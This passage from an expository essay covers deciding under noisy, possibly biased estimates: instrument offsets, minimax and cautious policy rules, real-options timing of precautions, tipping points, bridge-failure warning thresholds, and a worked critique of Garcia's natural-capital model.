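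Bach also simulated a system with four state variables and two instruments, each of which measured the sum of two variables. He repeatedly corrected the model by the average difference between its forecasts and the estimates made after each observation. The first correction removed much of the model's overall bias, but the bias then levelled off at about 0.39, close to the 0.38 that his theory predicts. At that point, according to the theory, the average gap between forecasts and observations is zero, so a good match between them is no evidence that bias is absent. Any gap may come from the model or the instruments, and Bach shows that the average correction mixes the two.

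### What reveals an offset

To learn the level of the state, the analyst needs information in which the offset does not appear in the same way.

Measuring a reference object is the most direct way to learn the offset. In the example without random error, measuring an object whose true value she knows exactly would reveal the offset, and therefore the state. If she knows the reference value only to within 0.1, s falls from 0.45 to 0.10. This works only if the instrument has the same offset for the reference as for what she wants to measure, and a scale that is accurate for a bag of flour may be wrong for a person.

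A second instrument also helps if its error is independent of the first one's. If it has an offset with the same variance of 0.25 and no random error, s falls from 0.45 to 0.33. But if the two offsets have a correlation of 0.8, s falls only to 0.43, and even 100 such instruments would lower it only to 0.41. Instruments of the same design often share errors, and so may tests of an AI model that all rely on written answers. An analyst who does not know the correlation should not count on the full benefit of the second instrument.

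Robot arms depend on this kind of help from a second sensor. Their gyroscopes, which measure rotation, have a slowly changing bias. *Invariant Stochastic Filtering on SE(3) for Inertial-Encoder State Estimation* (2026) adds the bias to the hidden variables and estimates it using joint-angle sensors. When the angle readings are temporarily unavailable, the filter sets the gain for the bias to zero, so that mismatches between predictions and measurements don't change the bias estimate while the bias can't be observed.

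The third source is an outcome that depends on the level of the state, not only on its changes. Suppose a thermometer in a cup of tea reads 82 degrees in a room known to be at 20 degrees, and the tea loses 2% of its excess over room temperature each minute. The fall in the reading depends on the tea's true temperature but not on the thermometer's offset, so if the reading falls by 1.2 degrees in a minute, the tea must be 60 degrees warmer than the room. Its true temperature is therefore 80 degrees, and the thermometer reads two degrees too high.

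Zhao, Duncan and Howey (2015), in *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries*, use a model of this kind to estimate the charge left in a battery when ageing or poor calibration has biased the sensors. They add the biases to the hidden variables, estimate them together with the charge, and test the method on a real lithium-ion cell. They find that the conditions under which the readings determine the hidden variables differ between their nonlinear model and a linear approximation to it. Bach likewise notes that an offset that is undetectable in a linear system may be detectable in a nonlinear one, because a constant shift changes how a nonlinear system moves.

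Using outcomes to learn the state has a serious drawback when the state is a danger, because the most informative outcome may be the harm itself. A man who does not trust his bathroom scale can find out whether he is too heavy for a ladder by climbing it, but if he is, the ladder may break and injure him.

### When only a bound on the offset is known

The readings do not show how large the offset is, so its standard deviation has to come from another source, such as past calibrations of similar instruments. Sometimes an engineer can say only that the offset is no larger than some bound B, and not which values within the bound are more likely.

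The simplest cautious approach is to assume the worst offset within the bound. Suppose that the analyst has 100 readings with a random error of 0.6, so the random part of the uncertainty is 0.06, and that B is 0.8. If she wants the risk to stay at or below 5% for every possible offset, her action threshold is

critical level − B − 1.64 × 0.06,

which is 0.90 below the critical level. The bound counts in full here, whereas independent errors add as squares and partly offset one another. The choice of assumption makes a considerable difference to the threshold:

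| Assumption about the offset | Action threshold for a 5% risk, after 100 readings |
|---|---|
| Treated as random error | 0.12 below the critical level |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.4 | 0.67 below |
| Any value within ±0.8, all equally likely | 0.72 below |
| Worst value within ±0.8 | 0.90 below |

Someone who wants to be at least 95% sure of the danger for every possible offset would wait until the estimate was 0.90 above the critical level. The two thresholds are 1.8 apart, and the readings cannot settle the disagreement when the estimate falls between them. Unlimited further readings would narrow this gap only to 1.6, twice the bound.

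Assuming that the offset is bounded can be less cautious than assuming that it is normally distributed. At a required probability of 0.1%, the normal distribution puts the threshold 1.25 below the critical level, while the worst case within the bound puts it only 0.99 below, because the bound excludes the extreme offsets that the normal distribution allows. For a catastrophe, the decision therefore depends heavily on whether the bound is correct, and the readings cannot confirm that it is.

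### Rules for the worst case

A decision rule is *minimax* if its worst-case expected loss is as small as possible. Minimax rules can lead to strange choices, even though they need no probabilities for the unknown quantity and so may seem well suited to an offset that nobody can estimate. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026) show this in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, which studies a policymaker who knows what she wants to achieve but has only a noisy estimate of what her policy does.

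Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by one point, and estimates that each unit of monetary tightening lowers it by X points, with a standard error of 0.5. The loss is the square of the remaining gap between inflation and its target. Under the *plug-in rule*, the bank treats the estimate as exact and tightens by 1/X. Under the *do-nothing rule*, it leaves policy unchanged. Under the *cautious rule*, which Fisher derived in 1962 and Brainard popularised in 1967, it tightens by X/(X² + 0.5²). If X is 1, the bank tightens by 1 unit under the plug-in rule and 0.8 under the cautious rule. If X is 0.1, it tightens by 10 units under the plug-in rule and 0.38 under the cautious rule.

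The plug-in rule responds so strongly to estimates near zero that its expected loss is infinite in this example. If the true effect is as large as the estimate's standard error, the rule also has a 31% chance of leaving the bank worse off than doing nothing would. The cautious rule is never worse on average than doing nothing if there is a single target and the estimate is unbiased.

With two or more targets, doing nothing becomes the only minimax rule. If, for example, tightening improved inflation by exactly as much as it worsened unemployment, it would be useless, and any response to a noisy estimate would do harm on average. Montiel Olea and colleagues nevertheless recommend the cautious rule. With a single policy instrument and unbiased, normally distributed errors, its expected loss is at most 10.4% higher than that of doing nothing, and it can be far lower when the estimate is informative.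 The 10.4% comes from a numerical search, while the bound they prove is 16.9%, or 86.6% with two instruments.

They also simulated decisions on American interest rates. The plug-in and cautious rules did about equally well in a typical case, and the cautious rule had the smaller loss 49.8% of the time. But the plug-in rule sometimes led to very large mistakes, so its average loss was higher than the cautious rule's by 10.2% of the loss from doing nothing.

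If the estimate could be biased, doing nothing becomes the only minimax rule even with a single target, however small the bound on the bias. When the true effect is close to zero, a small bias can make a useless policy look effective or reverse the apparent direction of its effect. With several targets, the 10.4% bound also no longer holds, because the worst-case loss of the cautious rule rises roughly in proportion to the possible bias when that bias is small.

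This argument depends on doing nothing being the safe default, so it does not justify delaying precautions whenever the evidence could be biased. In the central bank's problem, the loss from inaction is the same whatever the policy's true effect. When the unknown is the level of a danger, inaction leads to no loss if the state is below the critical level and a loss of L if it is above. Precautions that prevent the whole loss cost C in both cases, so they are the option with a fixed cost.

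The minimax rule then leads to the opposite choice. Suppose L is greater than C, and a rule leaves the precautions off with probability q when the state is just above the critical level. Its expected loss there is C + q(L − C), which is more than C whenever q is above zero. With normally distributed errors, q is above zero for any rule that ever leaves the precautions off because of the readings. The only minimax rule is therefore always to take precautions, even when the readings are unbiased and put the state far below the critical level. If the precautions have uncertain harms, neither option has a fixed loss, and this argument does not settle which to choose.

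Both versions of the rule protect against the worst case by ignoring all the evidence, which is a lot to give up. Montiel Olea and colleagues conclude that worst-case loss should not usually be the only criterion. Their advice to respond partially carries over best to precautions that can be taken in degrees, but the 10.4% guarantee does not carry over.

They also advise choosing a noisy estimator with little bias over a precise one that may be moderately biased, because the worst-case loss is much more sensitive to bias. Another reason for this choice is that averaging repeated readings reduces random error but does not remove a constant offset. An instrument with a random error of 0.6 and no offset has an s of 0.20 after nine readings. One with a random error of 0.1 and an unknown offset with a standard deviation of 0.4 is more accurate on the first reading, but its s is still 0.40 after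 nine.

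## Deciding whether to wait for a better estimate

The cost-loss rule compares starting precautions today with never starting them. Most decision-makers can also wait and decide again later, which was the better choice in Pindyck's ten-year example.

Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for $100 million, which it cannot get back. The barrier will prevent either $40 million or $200 million of damage, with equal probability, and a survey of the river will show which in a year. Both figures are present values on the day the town builds, and they are the same whether it builds now or in a year. Building now gains $20 million on average. If the town waits, it will build only if the survey gives the higher figure. It then gains $100 million half the time, which is worth $47 million today at a discount rate of 6%. The discounting already accounts for the year without protection. Waiting is therefore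 better by $27 million, because the town avoids the risk of spending $100 million to prevent $40 million of damage.

Waiting for the survey makes sense only because the spending is irreversible. If the town could resell the barrier for what it cost, it could build now and sell later if the survey showed the barrier wasn't worth keeping.

Irreversible harm, by contrast, is a reason to act sooner. Suppose the town also has a historic quarter worth $300 million, whose own flood wall is under repair until next year. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a flood destroys the quarter before then, waiting costs another $30 million on average, and the town should build now.

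### The standard rule

Information about a danger usually arrives a little at a time rather than from a single decisive survey. Pindyck models this by letting the harm from each unit of pollution change by random percentages, a process called geometric Brownian motion.

Let H be the expected harm, in present value, that precautions would avoid if they started now, and let C be their sunk cost. H grows by an average of α a year with volatility σ, and the discount rate is r, which must be greater than α. The action threshold for H follows in three steps:

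1. A decision-maker who waits holds an option to start later. Until she uses it, the option pays nothing, so its value has to grow at the rate r on average. A value of the form A × H^b does so if b is the positive root of ½σ²b(b − 1) + αb − r = 0.
2. At the threshold H*, the option is worth exactly what she gains by using it, so A × (H*)^b = H* − C.
3. The two sides must also have the same slope at H*, or she could do better by acting slightly earlier or later. This gives b × A × (H*)^(b − 1) = 1.

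Combining the last two equations gives

H* = b/(b − 1) × C.

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, she would act as soon as H exceeds C, but the standard rule is to wait until H reaches a certain multiple of C. With a discount rate of 0.06 and a drift of 0.02, that multiple is 2.4 if volatility is 0.2 and 4.1 if it is 0.4. It is 1.5 even with no volatility, because waiting saves interest on C while the harm is still growing.

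Irreversible harm lowers the threshold by making H larger, but it doesn't change the multiple. In Pindyck's model, the harm from one more ton of pollution is proportional to 1/(r + δ − α), where r is the discount rate, δ is the share of the pollutant that disappears each year, and α is the drift. If r − α is 4%, a pollutant that never disappears does 50% more harm per ton than one that disappears at 2% a year, so society should act at a yearly damage per unit of pollution that is a third lower.

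Pindyck treats the amount of pollution already in the environment as irrelevant to when the policy should start, since the policy cannot remove it. Basei and colleagues describe this step as a conjecture and prove it.

Pindyck also considers the case where the amount of pollution moves randomly while the harm function stays fixed. He finds that this volatility delays action too, and that the threshold for acting rises without limit as volatility grows. Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows that this result comes partly from letting the stock of pollution fall below zero. In his example, damage rises with the square of the stock, and society should act at 10.67 million tons without uncertainty. At a variance of 16, Pindyck's method gives a threshold of 25.75 million tons. If the stock cannot go negative, the threshold is 18.5 million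 tons, and it never exceeds 21.33 million however large the variance.

The result reverses if a larger stock fluctuates more. Emissions then increase both the average stock and its spread, and because damage rises with the square of the stock, a wider spread means more expected damage. Saphores finds that if this variability is high enough, society should cut emissions immediately. So volatility is a reason to wait only if it barely changes the expected benefit of acting.

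### How fast the estimate moves

The standard rule assumes the decision-maker can see H. If she has only an estimate, the value of waiting depends on how much her estimate will change, because she can act only on what she knows. Childs and colleagues use the term *revealed variance* for the rate at which the estimate changes.

Its size follows from a simple piece of accounting. Suppose that the state moves each month with a variance of Q, and that the estimation variance today is P. Seen from today, next month's state has a variance of P + Q. Next month's reading will divide this total into two parts. One part, P′, is the estimation variance that remains after the reading. The other part, V, is the variance of the change in her estimate. So P + Q = P′ + V, or

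V = Q − (P′ − P).

Revealed variance equals the variance rate of the state minus the rate at which estimation variance grows. This identity holds for a state with constant volatility whose drift does not depend on its level. If the state tends to return to a normal level, the identity needs another term. If the state changes by percentages, as H does, the identity applies to its logarithm.

In the monthly example of the Kalman filter, Q was 0.04 and one reading reduced P from 0.32 to 0.18. The identity gives a revealed variance of 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18 for that month, so the estimate moves far more than the state does. Falling uncertainty therefore favours waiting, because the estimate may soon be very different. The flood survey is an extreme case, in which all the uncertainty disappears on one day. But this extra reason to wait is temporary, because P cannot fall below zero and the extra movement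 over all future months therefore cannot add up to more than today's P.

After many months, P stops changing and the revealed variance equals Q. The decision-maker should then apply the same multiple as someone who sees the state perfectly, because uncertainty affects the multiple only through its growth, not its size.

A constant offset keeps s from falling but does not make it grow, so it gives no reason to lengthen or shorten the wait. It still affects the expected harm H, and hence the decision, if harm does not rise linearly.

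Olofsson (2015), in *A Brownian Optimal Switching Problem under Incomplete Information*, describes a case where uncertainty grows and then levels off. A manager can open or close a factory at a fixed cost, and its revenue moves randomly with a variance of 1 per year. She knows the revenue exactly at the start but has only a noisy record of it afterwards. If the noise parameter is 0.5, the estimation variance rises from 0 towards 0.5. The revealed variance is 0 at the start, 0.58 after six months and 0.93 after a year. Her estimate hardly moves at first because the noisy record adds little to what she already knows.

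Olofsson also proves that reducing the noise never lowers the manager's expected profit, even though noise can make it right to act earlier.

### When uncertainty keeps growing

Estimation variance can also grow without levelling off, as in the version of the asset model from Childs and colleagues where errors accumulate and never fade. To get the best estimate in that version, the owner combines her first valuation, which has the least error, with her latest, which has the most recent information, and ignores those in between. Childs and colleagues compare her to someone with deteriorating eyesight, who relies partly on what an object looked like when he could still see it well.

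If the true value has a volatility of σx and the noise a volatility of σy, the revealed variance is

σx² × σx² / (σx² + σy²).

Suppose that both volatilities are 0.4. The state's variance rate is then 0.16 a year. Because of the noise, half of this (0.08) adds to the estimation variance, and the other half is the revealed variance. Using 0.08 instead of 0.16 in the quadratic, again with a discount rate of 0.06 and a drift of 0.02, raises b from 1.32 to 1.50 and lowers the required multiple from 4.1 to 3.0.

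| Volatility of the noise | Yearly growth of estimation variance | Revealed variance | Required multiple of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0.16 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the noise is unlimited, the decision-maker learns nothing from the readings and should act as if there were no volatility. The volatility still exists, but she cannot respond to it, so it gives her no reason to wait.

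The multiple applies to the expected level of harm. If harm has a lognormal distribution, its expected level is higher than its median, and the gap widens as uncertainty grows. If the estimation variance starts at zero and grows by 0.08 a year, it reaches 0.8 after ten years, and the expected harm is then 1.49 times the median. At that point, an expected harm of 3.0 times the cost corresponds to a median of 2.0 times the cost. An analyst who treats the median as the best guess and waits for it to reach 3.0 times the cost will act too late.

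Childs and colleagues suggest that noise may explain why people sometimes exercise options earlier than standard models predict, but their paper does not test this explanation against others. The calculation assumes that nobody can recalibrate the readings. If recalibration is possible in a year, waiting may be worthwhile because recalibration will reduce the estimation variance.

### Errors that fade

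*Noisy Information and Investment Decisions* (Gauthier and Morellec, 1999) studies errors that tend to return to zero. It derives formulas for the value of an investment and the threshold at which to invest, and reports that the resulting option values are close to those observed in practice.

The identity implies that once the estimation variance has settled at its long-run level, the value of waiting is the same as under full information. Before then, the effect of estimation error on that value depends on whether the variance starts above or below its long-run level.

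The model of fading errors from Childs and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. In the earlier example, s settled at 0.25. If s starts at 0.40, the revealed variance is initially 0.048, nearly five times the state's variance rate of 0.01, so the decision-maker has much to learn and should be more willing to wait. If s starts at 0.10, perhaps because she has just paid for a careful inspection, the revealed variance is initially only 0.0013. Her estimate will hardly change for a while, and it will become less precise. A decision-maker with a fresh, precise estimate therefore has less reason to wait than one with an old, poor estimate of the same expected harm.

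### Paying for a better estimate

Decision-makers can often buy information instead of waiting for it. According to Childs and colleagues, this information is worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent between acting and not acting.

Suppose that precautions cost 100 and must start now or not at all, and that the harm they would avoid has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. If the expected harm is also 100, an exact measurement would save 8.0 on average by preventing mistakes. If the expected harm is 120, the measurement would save 1.7, and if it is 140, only 0.2. When the expected harm is far from the cost of precautions, even a large uncertainty may not justify a study, because the result would rarely change the decision.

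Childs and colleagues also find that it is better to buy information in small amounts when there are several opportunities to buy it. A cheap first study may make the answer clear, in which case starting with the most precise study would have wasted money. If the answer is still unclear, the decision-maker can order another study.

The incentives change when others can see the results for free. For instance, the first company to launch a product shows its competitors how large the market is. Each company may then wait for another to go first, and Childs and colleagues note that such delays can be very long if going first brings little advantage. Here the delay arises because one company pays for information that the others can also use, and it can occur even when everyone would gain from acting sooner.

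### Learning the trend

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows the drift but is uncertain about the level. When the decision-maker can see the level but doesn't know the drift, waiting does reduce the uncertainty, because each new observation provides evidence about the drift.

Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve analyse an investment of this kind in *Investment Timing under Incomplete Information* (2003). The investor sees the project's value exactly but does not know its underlying trend. Her decision depends on both the value and her belief about the trend, so it matters how the value reached its present level. A project that doubled in value in two years is more likely to have a strong upward trend than one that took ten.

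They prove that the investor always does better with an uncertain drift than with a known drift equal to the average, because she can invest if the trend turns out to be good and hold back if it does not. They also show that higher volatility does not always raise the value of the option to invest, partly because volatility makes the trend harder to see.

In the model of Basei and colleagues, the planner knows the cost of the policy but not whether the damage from each unit of pollution is rising or falling, and acts once a rise is probable enough. When volatility is low, the trend soon becomes clear, so the planner will probably either act at once or never act. When volatility is higher, there are more situations in which the planner should watch before deciding. More volatility sometimes raises the required probability and sometimes lowers it, whereas the usual result is an increase. The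 required probability is lower for pollutants that disappear slowly, because delay then does more lasting harm.

Learning a trend can take a very long time. In this model, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the true trend grows by an average of 2α²/σ² a year. Suppose that damage is rising by 2% a year and that the planner initially considers a rise and a fall equally likely. At the average rate of learning, the planner's probability of a rise reaches 90% after about 27 years if volatility is 0.1, and after about 440 years if it is 0.4. Waiting can reveal the trend in principle, but a planner who delays for that reason should first calculate how long it would take.

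### Tipping points

A tipping point is a level beyond which a system changes abruptly and perhaps permanently. Its location is usually uncertain, and often the only way to learn more about it is to move closer.

Suppose that the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and that everyone can see at once when the state crosses it. At 100, the next one-unit step has a 1% chance of crossing it. Reaching 150 safely shows that levels up to 150 are harmless, but it also means that the tipping point must lie between 150 and 200, so the next step has a 2% chance of crossing it. If each step brings a benefit of 1 and crossing the tipping point does harm of 60, society should stop at 140. Staying there reveals nothing more about the tipping point, so waiting for a better estimate would be pointless unless information came from another source.

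*Tipping* also complicates the advice to proceed slowly. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) considers the extraction of a reserve when the tipping point is unknown. For some parameters no optimal policy exists, and the policies that come closest to optimal extract very quickly to find the tipping point as soon as possible. Such a policy would be reckless if crossing caused a catastrophe that society could not survive. It also relies on seeing the crossing. The paper points to models by Guillouet and Martimort, and by Liski and Salanié, in which the crossing is invisible and the catastrophe comes later. With such a delay, reaching 150 without visible harm no longer proves that 150 is safe.

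*Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (Sims and Finnoff, 2016) combines a tipping point with sunk policy costs. It re-examines, under several kinds of uncertainty, the finding that sunk costs often affect timing more than irreversible damage does. In the model, the system may tip when damage passes a critical threshold or through a random event, and the planner may be uncertain about how the system moves and when it will tip. The example is the invasion of Lake Michigan by Asian carp. In a sole-authored abstract of the same work, Sims suggests that some lasting disputes over environmental policy may come from different beliefs about how irreversible the damage is and from different definitions of precaution.

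An earlier version, *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014), describes policy as depending on two thresholds, one environmental and one economic. The distinction matters because precautions may prevent much less once the system has tipped. Once carp are established in a lake, for example, a barrier can no longer keep the lake free of them. Evidence that the danger is greater than expected can then weaken the case for a precaution meant to prevent tipping, but may strengthen the case for one that limits the consequences.

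When a government can switch precautions on and off, the best policy can be to alternate between periods of strong and weak action, as in *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction* (Tankov and De Angelis, 2025). In its model, nobody knows how much more carbon the world can emit before a climate tipping point, or can tell for certain when that point has passed. People are reluctant to cut emissions before tipping occurs and want to avoid the physical risks afterwards. The best policy at any time depends on the remaining carbon budget and the perceived probability that tipping has already occurred.

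The noise explains much of this alternation. A run of alarming readings raises the perceived probability and leads to a strong policy, and a run of reassuring ones may later weaken it, even if the climate has not changed. A change of policy therefore does not prove that the earlier decision was mistaken. Switching costs limit how often policy should change. Olofsson's manager, for example, may keep a factory open at a small loss to avoid paying to close and reopen it. Governments with high switching costs should likewise leave a gap between their thresholds for starting and stopping precautions. If a policy cannot be reversed, alternation is impossible, and waiting becomes valuable again.

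### Fixed and re-optimised thresholds

An organisation may prefer to announce one threshold and keep to it. This works well if costs, volatility and estimation uncertainty stay the same. If they change, the best threshold changes with them.

*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for bridges with growing fatigue cracks. A manager can either keep a bridge open or issue a warning and close it. She cannot see the state of the structure directly, so she estimates it from stress measurements. At each decision date, a computer simulates many possible futures, including the measurements the sensors may produce, and finds the threshold probability of failure that gives the lowest expected cost. The manager closes the bridge if the currently predicted probability is at or above that threshold.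 Otherwise she keeps it open and repeats the calculation with new data.

In one example, a steel railway bridge in Sweden, a warning threshold set once and never changed has an expected cost of €3.31 million. Re-optimising the threshold reduces that by 61%, to €1.287 million. No warning comes for at least 50 months with the fixed threshold, compared with 24 months with the re-optimised one.

These figures probably overstate what a manager could have achieved, because at each decision date the Swedish calculation used the next five sets of measurements, which did not yet exist. Both costs are also model estimates, since the bridge did not collapse and nobody ran the two policies side by side.

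A second example, from a cable-stayed bridge in China, used forecasts in place of later measurements. The method gave a warning for one cable in month 53, and inspectors found broken wires in that cable in the sixth year. It gave no warning for a healthy cable nearby. This is a fairer test of the method, but two cables are too few to show much about how often it would raise false alarms or miss failures.

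Li and colleagues also prove that re-optimising never has a higher expected cost than any fixed threshold, provided that the models of damage, measurements and costs are correct and the manager updates her beliefs exactly. This is because she can still choose the old threshold at every date, so she changes it only if she expects to do better. The proof ignores error in the simulations.

Persistent error can break these assumptions. In the formula that Li and colleagues use for stress, uncertainty falls with every new batch of data, even an anomalous one. They acknowledge that correlated stress cycles could make the manager overconfident, and suggest correcting for this with an effective sample size or a likelihood that allows for the correlation. Without such a correction, she would underestimate her uncertainty every time she re-optimised the threshold.

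## A full model: when to protect an unobserved stock of natural capital

Garcia, an economist at Luxembourg's central bank, combines a noisy estimate and an irreversible decision in one model. A policymaker is responsible for a stock of natural capital, such as a forest or a fishery, that declines on average and also moves at random. She sees only a noisy signal of the stock. She can pay a one-off cost at any time to freeze the stock permanently at its current level.

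He concludes that a noisier signal justifies adopting the policy more readily, and that noise can reverse the usual effect of volatility. A calculation from his equations supports the second conclusion but gives the first a different meaning.

### The policymaker's problem

Let x be the stock. In each period of three years it falls by 1% on average, with random percentage shocks whose variance is Q. If the policymaker freezes it at level x, society gains

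x^α/α − C.

Here C is the cost of the policy, such as lost jobs, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each extra unit of nature worth less than the one before. She gains nothing until she acts. She discounts future gains at 15% a period, or about 5% a year. In most examples α is 0.6 and C is 0.5.

In Pindyck's model, society acts when the damage from pollution is high enough, but here the policymaker acts when the stock is *above* a threshold, because the policy preserves whatever is left and a larger stock is worth more. A lower threshold makes adoption easier. Garcia compares this to selling an asset with a fluctuating price, which makes sense only when the price is high. If the stock has fallen far below the threshold, the policymaker waits for it to recover, and if it never does, she never acts.

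If she could see the stock, she should follow a version of the standard rule and act once the benefit, x^α/α, reaches b/(b − α) times the cost, where b is the positive root of ½Qb(b − 1) − 0.01b − 0.15 = 0. At Q = 1, b is 1.26 and the required multiple is 1.9, which puts the threshold at a stock of 0.40. An ordinary cost-benefit test would accept the policy at 0.13. If the stock starts at half the 0.40 threshold, it has a 49% chance of ever reaching it, so about half the time she would never protect the stock.

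More volatility makes her wait for a higher stock, as in Pindyck's model. Raising Q from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the multiple from 1.7 to 2.0 and the threshold from 0.33 to 0.44.

### Estimating the stock

With only a signal to go on, the policymaker uses a continuous version of the Kalman filter to track the logarithm of the stock. Her belief about the log stock is normal, with mean m and variance P, so her belief about the stock itself is lognormal, with a median of e^m. The variance changes at the rate

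dP/dt = Q − P²/n²,

where n is the noise in the signal. The stock's movement adds uncertainty at the rate Q, and the signal removes it at the rate P²/n². The two balance at

P* = n√Q,

and P moves towards this level wherever it starts. If Q and n are both 1, P* is also 1. Even after years of readings, she can then be 95% sure only that the stock is within a factor of seven of her median estimate.

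Garcia solved the problem numerically and expressed each threshold as a value of e^m. He first found that a noisier signal lowers the threshold. He explains that noise makes the policymaker's inference less precise, so she lowers her threshold to limit the losses from the stock's decline. In the paper's French summary, he concludes that incomplete information should not be an excuse for delaying environmental protection.

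His second finding is that the effect of volatility on the threshold can reverse over time. If P starts at 1 and n is 1, raising Q from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the initial threshold from 0.31 to 0.26. Four periods later, when P has settled, the same increase raises the threshold from 0.26 to 0.30.

### Why noise lowers the threshold

If P starts at P* and stays there, the revealed variance, P²/n², equals Q. The estimate m also has the same drift as the log stock, so it moves exactly as the log stock would. Waiting is therefore worth as much as it would be with perfect information.

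Noise does change the expected benefit of acting at a given median. For a lognormal belief, the expected value of x^α is

e^(αm + α²P/2) = (e^m × e^(αP/2))^α.

The uncertain stock is thus worth as much to her as a known stock of e^m × e^(αP/2). She should act when this equivalent known stock reaches the full-information threshold, x*. Stated as a median, the threshold is

x* × e^(−αP/2).

Garcia does not give this formula, but it follows from his equations and reproduces his results. At Q = 0.5, x* is 0.327 and P is 0.71, so the formula gives 0.264. At Q = 1.5, x* is 0.438 and P is 1.22, so it gives 0.303. These match his settled thresholds of 0.26 and 0.30. (One passage in his paper gives P* as Q, not √Q, when n is 1. That appears to be a slip, since it would put both thresholds at 0.28.)

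So the threshold falls because he states it as the median of a skewed belief. The same decision rule looks different when stated in other ways, as these figures for Q = 1 show:

| Signal noise, n | Threshold for the median stock | Threshold for the equivalent known stock | Threshold for the mean stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
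| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

In every row, the policymaker acts when the expected benefit is 1.9 times the cost. If uncertainty grows while the median stays the same, the mean rises, and so does the expected benefit. If the mean stays the same, more uncertainty lowers the expected benefit, because the benefit curve flattens as the stock grows. More noise would therefore raise the threshold for an agency that tracks the mean of its belief and lower it for one that tracks the median.

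The stock's decline does not explain the result either, because the factor e^(−αP/2) does not depend on the rate of decline. Noise would lower the median threshold by the same percentage if the stock were stable on average. Garcia comes close to identifying the cause in an appendix, where he argues that the expected reward at a given m increases with P. But a larger expected reward at the same median does not mean that the policymaker has less reason to wait. When uncertainty is constant, a noisy signal does not justify accepting a smaller expected benefit.

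The same conversion explains why, in his results with constant uncertainty, noise weakens the effect of volatility. Raising Q from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the required multiple from 1.7 to 2.0 with or without noise, but it also raises P*, which lowers the median threshold. At n = 1, the formula's median threshold peaks at about 0.305, when Q is close to 2. As Q rises further, the median threshold falls, even though the expected benefit the policymaker requires keeps rising.

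### When uncertainty rises or falls

The reversal in the second finding does involve the value of waiting. P starts at 1 whether Q is 0.5 or 1.5, so the estimate initially has the same variance rate in both cases. That rate is twice the stock's when Q = 0.5, because the policymaker is still learning where the stock stands, but only two-thirds of the stock's when Q = 1.5, and her estimate is becoming less accurate.

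Converted into expected benefits, Garcia's threshold at Q = 0.5 falls from about 2.0 times the cost initially to 1.7 times once P has settled. At Q = 1.5, it rises from about 1.8 times the cost to 2.0 times.

Volatility also increases the loss from delay. Because the benefit curve flattens, random movement reduces the expected benefit over time. Random movement and the stock's decline together reduce it at a rate of 6.6% a period at Q = 0.5 and 18.6% at Q = 1.5. The loss from higher volatility begins immediately, while the gain from waiting depends on how much her estimate moves and increases only as P grows.

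Volatility can also bring action forward for reasons unrelated to noise. *On the Role of Uncertainty in Timing Environmental Policies* treats economic and ecological risks together. According to its abstract, greater volatility speeds up policy adoption when the two risks are positively correlated and delays it when they are negatively correlated.

In the model of Basei and colleagues, the required probability of a rising cost trend also increases over time, but here the increase results from how they state the threshold. They interpret it as growing reluctance to rush. But the planner learns the trend from the cost itself, so the same probability at a later date implies a lower current cost. If volatility is 0.2 and the probability is the same after ten years as at the start, the cost must have fallen by 18%. The combinations of cost and probability that justify action stay the same, and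 the planner needs a higher probability later to make up for the lower cost.

### Adding a deadline

Without a deadline, a policymaker who never acts gets zero, however far the stock falls. Garcia also considers a deadline of one period, or three years, by which the policymaker must adopt the policy whatever the stock. If the stock has collapsed by then, she pays C for almost no benefit. This makes waiting for a high stock less attractive, so the threshold is lower and falls further as the deadline approaches.

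With a deadline, the effect of volatility on the threshold depends on α even under full information. If α is above roughly 0.85, the benefit is nearly proportional to the stock, and more volatility raises the threshold. If α is lower, the policymaker is more averse to bad outcomes, and more volatility lowers the threshold.

A deadline changes x*, but if P is constant, the median threshold is still x* multiplied by e^(−αP/2) at every date. P changes over time in some of his numerical examples with a deadline, and one of these seems to contradict his first finding. At α = 0.95 and Q = 0.5, the initial threshold is 0.62 with full information and 0.65 with slight noise (n = 0.5). With constant uncertainty, it would have been 0.52.

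Garcia says only that P does not start at P* in these examples. To get a threshold above 0.62, it must start above P*, which is 0.35 here. If it started below, the estimate would move less than the stock, which would reduce the value of waiting, and stating the threshold as a median would lower it further. A starting variance of 1, which he uses in his examples without a deadline, roughly reproduces the 0.65. With that value, his thresholds for α = 0.95 imply these required benefits:

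| Volatility, Q | Signal noise, n | Garcia's threshold | Direction of P | Expected benefit required, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.62 | zero throughout | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | falls from 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.46 | falls from 1 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | none | 0.74 | zero throughout | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | falls from 1 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.41 | rises from 1 | 1.4 |

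A policymaker with full information knows the stock from the start, whereas one with a slightly noisy signal starts with a poor estimate and will soon learn much more, which gives her a strong reason to wait. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of noise with the effect of a poor initial estimate. In three of the four noisy cases, she requires a larger expected benefit than with full information, even though her median threshold is lower in two of them. In the last case, where her uncertainty grows, she requires a smaller one.

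### How far the results carry

Garcia describes his parameters as arbitrary, and some of them are extreme. At Q = 1, the average stock falls by about a quarter over 90 years, but the median stock falls by 40% every three years. The average falls so slowly only because the stock multiplies on a few lucky paths. The numbers are useful for illustrating how the model works, but not for setting a threshold for a real ecosystem.

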